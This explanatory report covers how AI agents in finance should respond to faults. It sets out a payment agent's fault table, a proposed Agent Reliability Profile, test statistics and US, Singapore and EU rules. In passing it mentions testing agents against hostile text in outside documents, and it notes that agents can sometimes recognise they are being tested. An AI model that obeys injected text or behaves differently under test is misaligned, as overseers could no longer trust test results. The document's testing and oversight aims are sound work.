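When a model provider has an outage, its customers' agents stop while others continue. Regulators could use outages to test whether agents affect the market, by checking whether the shares those agents usually trade become less volatile or harder to sell. A model update allows a similar comparison if customers receive it on different days. Robinhood's expansion to all its customers in September is less useful, because people may have agents trade shares that were already volatile.

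Limits at each firm and broker would probably be enough if agents were no more likely than other small investors to sell at the same time, or if they accounted for little of the selling during sharp falls. If agents at different brokers sold the same shares within minutes of each other and made up much of the selling, those limits would need to be coordinated. Before deciding whether the limits should stop agents completely, regulators would also need to know who was buying at the time. Halting agents that are selling could protect the market, but halting agents that are buying could repeat the withdrawal of buyers in 2010.

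## Specifying and testing failure behaviour

Halting agents can steady a market if they are selling, but it removes buyers if they are buying. Inside a single company, the right response also depends on what the agent was about to do and what has gone wrong. If its balance feed freezes, a payment agent can still summarise an invoice but shouldn't send a wire. If the bank's reply to a wire gets lost, the software can resend the order with its original idempotency key, without halting or asking anyone. The company can therefore choose a response for each combination of action and fault, rather than one policy for the whole agent, provided it does so before the fault occurs.

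### Matching the response to the action and the fault

For the payment agent, the choices might look like this:

| Action | A call fails temporarily | The data are old, missing or contradictory | Authority is missing or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read or analyse | Retry | Carry on and show the age of the data | Stop, and don't look for a way round the refusal |
| Draft | Retry | Carry on and mark the gap in the draft | Carry on, but send nothing |
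| Change an internal record | Retry with a key | Wait until the data pass their checks | Hand over |
| Move money | Retry with the original key | Stop, and hand over if a deadline is near | Hold the payment and hand over |

Each of the three views fits some of the cases in the table. Temporary failures call for retries, while disputes over authority mostly need a person because retrying won't settle them. Stopping is most justified when the agent would otherwise move money based on doubtful data, since a mistake there is hard to reverse and the agent may not notice it.

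The right entry also depends on how quickly the agent must respond and what happens if it does nothing. The handover described earlier took 45 minutes, which is too long for a trading agent with a half-built hedge, so that agent needs an automatic response. If the salary data look wrong on payday, a company might pay everyone last month's net wage and correct the difference later, rather than leave staff unpaid. Somebody has to approve this reduced service in advance, because an agent shouldn't improvise it during a failure.

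### The Agent Reliability Profile

A bank, auditor or customer can't judge such a table without knowing which agent it covers and under what conditions. Hsu and colleagues propose a standard format for this information, the Agent Reliability Profile, in a September 2026 working draft. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States.

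A Profile describes one deployment, D, meaning a particular model together with its software, tools, credentials and owner. The claim has five parts:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier, O is the operating domain, A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and C is the set of controls. The institution claims that the agent works reliably within these limits and makes no claim beyond them. A tester can work out from each part what would disprove it. For a payment agent that handles only invoices up to $25,000, the claim could read as follows.

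| Part | Claim | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| T | The agent works without approval and enters a safe state if it can't continue | In a test, it keeps paying after a fault |
| O | Domestic supplier invoices in dollars | It pays an invoice in euros instead of stopping |
| A⁺ | Read, analyse, draft, and pay up to $25,000 | Its credential also allows other actions |
| A⁻ | Contact suppliers, edit the supplier file, change permissions, create other agents | It can do any of these |
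| C | Payment caps, account matching, idempotency keys, kill switch | A control exists on paper but not in the running system |

Knight Capital would have failed on the last row. It had a $2 million position limit that no software enforced.

The autonomy tier determines who or what takes over when the agent cannot continue. At T0 the agent only reads or suggests, and a person does the task. At T1 it carries out single actions that a person starts, and that person remains in charge. T2, T3 and T4 are the three arrangements described earlier. T2 requires approval before each action, and the approver is the fallback. T3 allows handover on request, and the fallback is the person who takes over. T4 gives notice only after the action, and the fallback is the system itself, which must enter a tested safe state. Deployments with no specified limits or fallback get the status U, for unprofiled, and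 the institution must then fix the gap, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

Hsu and colleagues assign one tier to a whole deployment, but the payment agent fits two. It pays small invoices on its own, as at T4, and waits for approval above $25,000, as at T2. The company could solve this by running small and large payments as two deployments with separate credentials, and the claim above assumes that it has. The handling of changed bank details then fits T4 too, because software holds the invoice whether or not a clerk answers.

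Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo.

| Class | Example | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse | Reconcile accounts in memory | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a memo | Full |
| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest how to resolve an alert | Full |
| A5 Write to internal records | Update a customer record | Reversible |
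| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Partial |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Place a hold on funds | Partial |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire | None |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | None, and it has legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | None, and it adds risk |
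| A12 Delegate | Create another agent | Extends what the agent can do |

The classes are useful for a first sort, but they can hide risks that come from combining actions. Changing a supplier's account number looks like an ordinary A5 update, which staff can easily reverse. But if the same agent can also move funds, that update lets it send money to anyone. Hsu and colleagues recognise this problem in groups of agents, where one retrieves data, another builds a transaction and a third submits it. A single agent with both permissions poses the same problem, so the company should explicitly prohibit edits to the supplier file.

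### When a claim expires

A Profile lasts for a fixed period or until a material change, whichever comes first. The limit is one month in both of the draft's worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that triages financial-crime alerts. Changes that normally void a Profile include a new operating domain, a more consequential class of action, the removal of a critical control, new access, and new ways for agents to delegate work. A new model or new surrounding software also voids it if the change could alter the tested behaviour. Smaller changes may require only a partial retest.

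The payment company would therefore need a new claim before the agent paid its first foreign supplier. An email tool for writing to suppliers would add class A7 and also require a new claim.

Many banks build their agents on a shared internal platform, and Hsu and colleagues would give the platform its own Profile. Each agent's Profile would build on the platform's, so the bank wouldn't need to retest shared controls for each agent. But a single breach of the platform's limits would void all these Profiles. If the bank's rule were to halt every agent with a void Profile, one faulty control could stop hundreds of services at once. The bank should decide beforehand which services can continue in read-only mode and which have a manual substitute.

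Evidence for a claim has three possible levels. At Level 1, the institution compiles its documents and settings without running any tests. At Level 2, the institution tests the agent, and at Level 3, a qualified outsider does. A Profile's headline level is the lowest of the levels achieved for its tier, domain, actions and controls. If an outsider has tested the payment agent's controls but the institution has only described the agent's permitted actions, the Profile is Level 1.

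The Profile is still a proposal, and Hsu and colleagues report no field results. They plan to start by checking whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. The plan allows for ending the project if Profiles prove expensive to produce or don't help anyone make decisions. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that firms have an incentive to classify their agents favourably, and that nobody yet knows which measures in a Profile best predict real incidents.

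### A specification for the payment agent

A Profile records which controls an agent has, but engineers also need to know what should happen when each fault occurs. The specification below covers five faults and applies to payments of every size. Its limits are illustrative, and the company would have to adjust them to its own bank, staff and deadlines.

| Fault | Detector | Immediate response | Safe state | Who is told | Condition for resuming |
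|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale balance feed | The bank's own time on the balance is more than five minutes old | Block new payment orders and keep querying the balance | The agent reads invoices and queues drafts | The duty clerk at once, and the finance manager an hour before the bank's cut-off | Two fresh balances in a row agree with the ledger, and code rechecks every queued order |
| Timeout after sending | No reply from the bank within 30 seconds | Code resends the order with its original key, up to six times | The invoice is marked "unknown" and its money stays reserved, while other payments continue | The duty clerk, if the sixth retry fails | The bank confirms or finally rejects that order |
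| Changed bank details | The account on the invoice differs from the supplier file | Hold this invoice | No money goes to either account, and the file stays as it is | A clerk who can call the supplier | The supplier confirms on a known number, and a second person approves the change to the file |
| Conflicting approvals | The approval system holds both a "pay" and a "hold" for one invoice | Apply the hold | The invoice stays unpaid | Both people, and the manager whom the policy names | That manager records a decision, and all required approvals match the amount and account |
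| Replaced model | The model name in a reply is not on the tested list | Discard the reply and withdraw permission to pay | Read-only mode | The agent's owner and the risk team | The new model passes the tests, and the owner signs a new Profile |

Every detector in the table is fixed code, with the agent's own doubts as an extra trigger.

The faults affect different amounts of work. Changed bank details hold up one invoice, a stale balance stops all new payments, and replacing the model removes the agent's permission to make any payments.

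Resuming is stricter than stopping in each row, for the same reason as in the automatic trading halt described earlier.

Some faults get past these detectors. A provider can change a model without changing its name, and only the morning test cases described earlier would reveal the change. A supplier of banking software may do the same. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports a warning from the law firm Polsinelli that a vendor can switch underlying models or add agents under a contract that predates them. Polsinelli recommends a contract clause requiring notice of material changes, which would let the company learn of a new model before its software had to detect it.

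The specification also needs a default for each deadline. Ordinary invoices can wait until the next day, but staff upload payroll and tax payments to the bank by hand.

### Testing with faults, one at a time and together

The company can test the specification by running the agent in a copy of its systems with a simulated bank. The bank keeps a ledger that the agent can't see, and testers judge each run by that ledger instead of the agent's own report.

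Each row needs several versions of its fault. For the timeout, the simulated bank might execute the order and drop the reply, lose the order, or execute it two hours late. All three versions should end with exactly one payment. For the stale balance, testers can freeze the figure but keep updating the fetch time. A detector that relies on the fetch time will miss this fault. For the replaced model, testers can substitute a different model under the old name, which tests the morning cases as well as the name check.

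Testers also need runs without a fault, because an agent that blocks every payment would pass all the tests above. They should record how often the agent stops without a reason, how long it takes to reach the safe state and whether the right person receives the message. Hsu and colleagues recommend reporting such measures separately, rather than combining them into one score, and setting the minimum results before the tests begin. A company that sets them afterwards can choose a pass mark its agent already meets. Their list of situations to test includes handovers that arrive late, hostile text in outside documents and requests just beyond the agent's domain.

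The company should first compare its documents with the agent's settings, because this takes little work. If the policy limits the agent to reading the supplier file but the agent's credential also lets it write to the file, the company has found a serious fault without running the agent.

Faults often occur together, and testing them together can expose contradictions in the specification. Suppose a bank outage freezes the balance feed and makes 20 orders time out. The first row of the table blocks payment orders, while the second resends those that timed out. If the block also covered resends, the 20 orders would stay unresolved until the feed recovered. The block should therefore cover only new orders. Code may still resend an old order because the money for it is already reserved and the key prevents a duplicate.

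The same outage might also switch the agent to a backup model, which puts it in read-only mode. The retries can continue because fixed code, not the model, handles them. The clerk should receive one message listing the 20 invoices, since 20 separate messages would take longer to read and might cause the clerk to miss something else.

Five faults make ten pairs, or 20 if the sequence matters, and it can matter a great deal. A payment that times out just before the balance feed freezes was based on a good balance, but one sent after the freeze should not have been sent. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the list of faults grows, so the company should start with faults that share a cause, such as a bank outage, and those that affect the same payment.

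A test environment will always be simpler than the company's real systems. Agents can sometimes recognise that they are in a test, which Hsu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem for benchmarks. The company can partly check its test results by drilling the kill switch during normal operation, at a quiet hour, with staff ready to reconcile any order already in transit.

### How many runs are enough

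Because a language model can act differently each time, a single clean run shows little. Suppose an agent completes each task correctly with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. Its chance of completing 100 tasks in a row without an error is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. For a 95% chance of 100 clean tasks, it would need to be right about 99.95% of the time. Even then, a company that makes 5,000 payments a month should expect two or three errors.

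Test results look better than they are for a related reason. If an agent fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean runs, at 95% confidence, testers set this equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 runs are too few to show that. One failure in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

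The number of mistakes a 1% limit allows depends on how often the fault occurs. About 100 payments a month time out at this company, so an agent that mishandles 1% of timeouts makes about one mistake a month. If the balance feed freezes four times a year, an agent that mishandles 1% of freezes makes one mistake every 25 years on average. But a mishandled freeze could affect a whole morning's payments, so the number of test runs should reflect both how common the fault is and how much it could cost.

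The formula assumes independent runs, and repeating one scenario doesn't provide them. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten invoices, each tested 30 times. If results for the same invoice have a correlation of 0.2, the formula used earlier for correlated traders gives

300 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 44

independent runs. These limit the failure rate only to about 7%. Varying the invoices, suppliers and timing is therefore more useful than repeating a few scenarios.

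Repeated runs of the same scenario still show whether the agent is consistent. An agent that handles a fault correctly 90% of the time will pass five runs in a row only 59% of the time. If testers counted a scenario as passed after one success in five, they would almost never see the problem. For payments, they should count a scenario as passed only if every run succeeds.

Testing the five faults and ten pairs with 300 runs each takes 4,500 runs. At a dollar a run, that would cost $4,500 for every new model. The company can reduce the number of runs by moving decisions from the model into fixed code. A rule that rejects old balances always gives the same result for the same inputs, so it needs tests on either side of the five-minute limit rather than hundreds of repeats. Code that handles several orders at once can still fail unpredictably, so tests of retries and reservations need more repeats.

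### What the rules require

Financial regulators do not yet require such a specification for AI agents in general, but older rules on trading and operational resilience apply whether or not a firm uses AI.

In the United States, the main guidance on testing models does not cover AI agents. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced 2011 guidance on how banks should develop, validate and monitor models. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. The guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, but regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads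 to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

SR 26-2 also excludes software that follows fixed rules without any statistical or economic theory behind it. If a bank ran the payment agent, the guidance would cover a conventional fraud-scoring model in the same process but not the agent or the checks around it. A bank that tested only what the guidance covers could therefore leave the agent that moves the money untested.

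The OCC (2026) has since announced, in April, that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In October, US regulators were asking banks how they limit agents, audit the agents' decisions and shut them down, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for both technologies, which it calls "super intelligence". The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* describes 16 components in six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Some cover how a bank would contain and recover from an AI failure while keeping critical operations going, suspend a system, and reverse harmful actions. The framework adds no requirements, and banks don't have to assess themselves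 against it. An examiner could use it to ask a bank for something like the table above, but not having one wouldn't in itself break a rule.

Singapore has a more detailed model for controlling an agent's actions. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), with financial and technology companies, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which places a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the checkpoint's parts. One part confirms that the agent is registered, and another stores the institution's rules. A "disposition engine" compares the proposed action with those rules, and a tamper-evident log records the decision.

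The engine has four possible outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute and observe. The first three correspond closely to stopping, handing over and carrying on. An $18,400 invoice from a known supplier would go through automatically, a $48,000 invoice with only one approval would go to a person, and an order from an unregistered agent would fail. The checkpoint needs good data as well as good rules, because an order based on a truncated list of payments can satisfy every rule about amounts. It also has nothing to check when an agent stops proposing actions.

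Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR is for agents that act by themselves, for example by initiating payments or submitting trading orders, not for those that only make recommendations. SAFR is voluntary, and Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation and doesn't anticipate future guidance.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it covers few of the agents discussed here. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Ways to achieve this include backup and fail-safe plans.

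The high-risk list contains two uses specific to finance. One is assessing individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, except to detect fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. An agent that pays suppliers, trades shares or assesses loans to companies is therefore not high-risk on these grounds. The duties for both uses were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

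Even where Article 15 applies, it may be hard to use for agents. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor measures of an agent's performance, although robustness comes closest. The payment agent, for example, can read every invoice accurately and still pay one twice. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that the Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, whereas an agent adapts and takes long sequences of actions.

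Neither the US bank guidance nor SAFR directly applies to an ordinary company that uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The company's main outside constraints are its contract with the bank and any limits the bank places on the payment channel.

### Prescribing controls or disclosing them

Regulators could require particular controls, such as a kill switch or a cap that the agent cannot alter, or they could let each firm choose its controls and require only that it disclose them and show that they work. Hsu and colleagues take the second approach in the Agent Reliability Profile, which would record a firm's controls and test whether they exist, but leave the choice of controls to the firm and its regulators. They describe SAFR as more prescriptive because it specifies a checkpoint that every action must pass, although no firm has to adopt SAFR.

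Those who favour disclosure can point to how fast the technology changes. An opinion article in American Banker suggests that US agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because any fixed framework would soon be out of date. Firms also use agents for very different things, and a rule that suits a payment agent might require useless approval steps for an agent that summarises research. The OCC seems to share this concern. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC's framework mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do and calls for more control where the consequences are greater. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has asked how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from a properly controlled experiment.

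Prescribing identical controls also brings back the risk that every firm's agents stop trading at once. Disclosure would at least let the regulator see whether many firms had chosen the same threshold.

Disclosure, however, doesn't repair a weak control. A firm can accurately report that its agent has no loss limit and keep trading, and its customers may not understand what that means. Another article in American Banker criticises SR 26-2 for leaving bankers to sort out many questions about agentic AI themselves. Smaller banks may lack the staff to do so. Customers, suppliers and other traders also bear some of the cost of a firm's failures. Knight's compliance review in 2011 was close to a disclosure exercise, and it did not identify the missing controls.

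Trading rules already combine the two approaches. The US market access rule requires brokers to block oversized orders, but each broker sets its own threshold. Regulators could do the same for agents that move money or trade by requiring a limit the agent cannot change, a way to stop the agent without its cooperation, and a tested procedure for unresolved orders. Firms would choose and disclose the numbers. These requirements don't depend on which model a firm uses, so a new model wouldn't make them obsolete.

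The case for prescribing controls is weaker for agents that only read and draft, because their errors are usually easier to correct. Disclosure may be enough for these agents if it is informative. Regulators could test this by collecting Profiles from a group of banks and comparing them with later incidents. If banks with weaker controls on paper had no more incidents than the others, the Profiles would be measuring the wrong things. If those banks had more incidents and still didn't improve their controls, regulators would have good reason to prescribe them.
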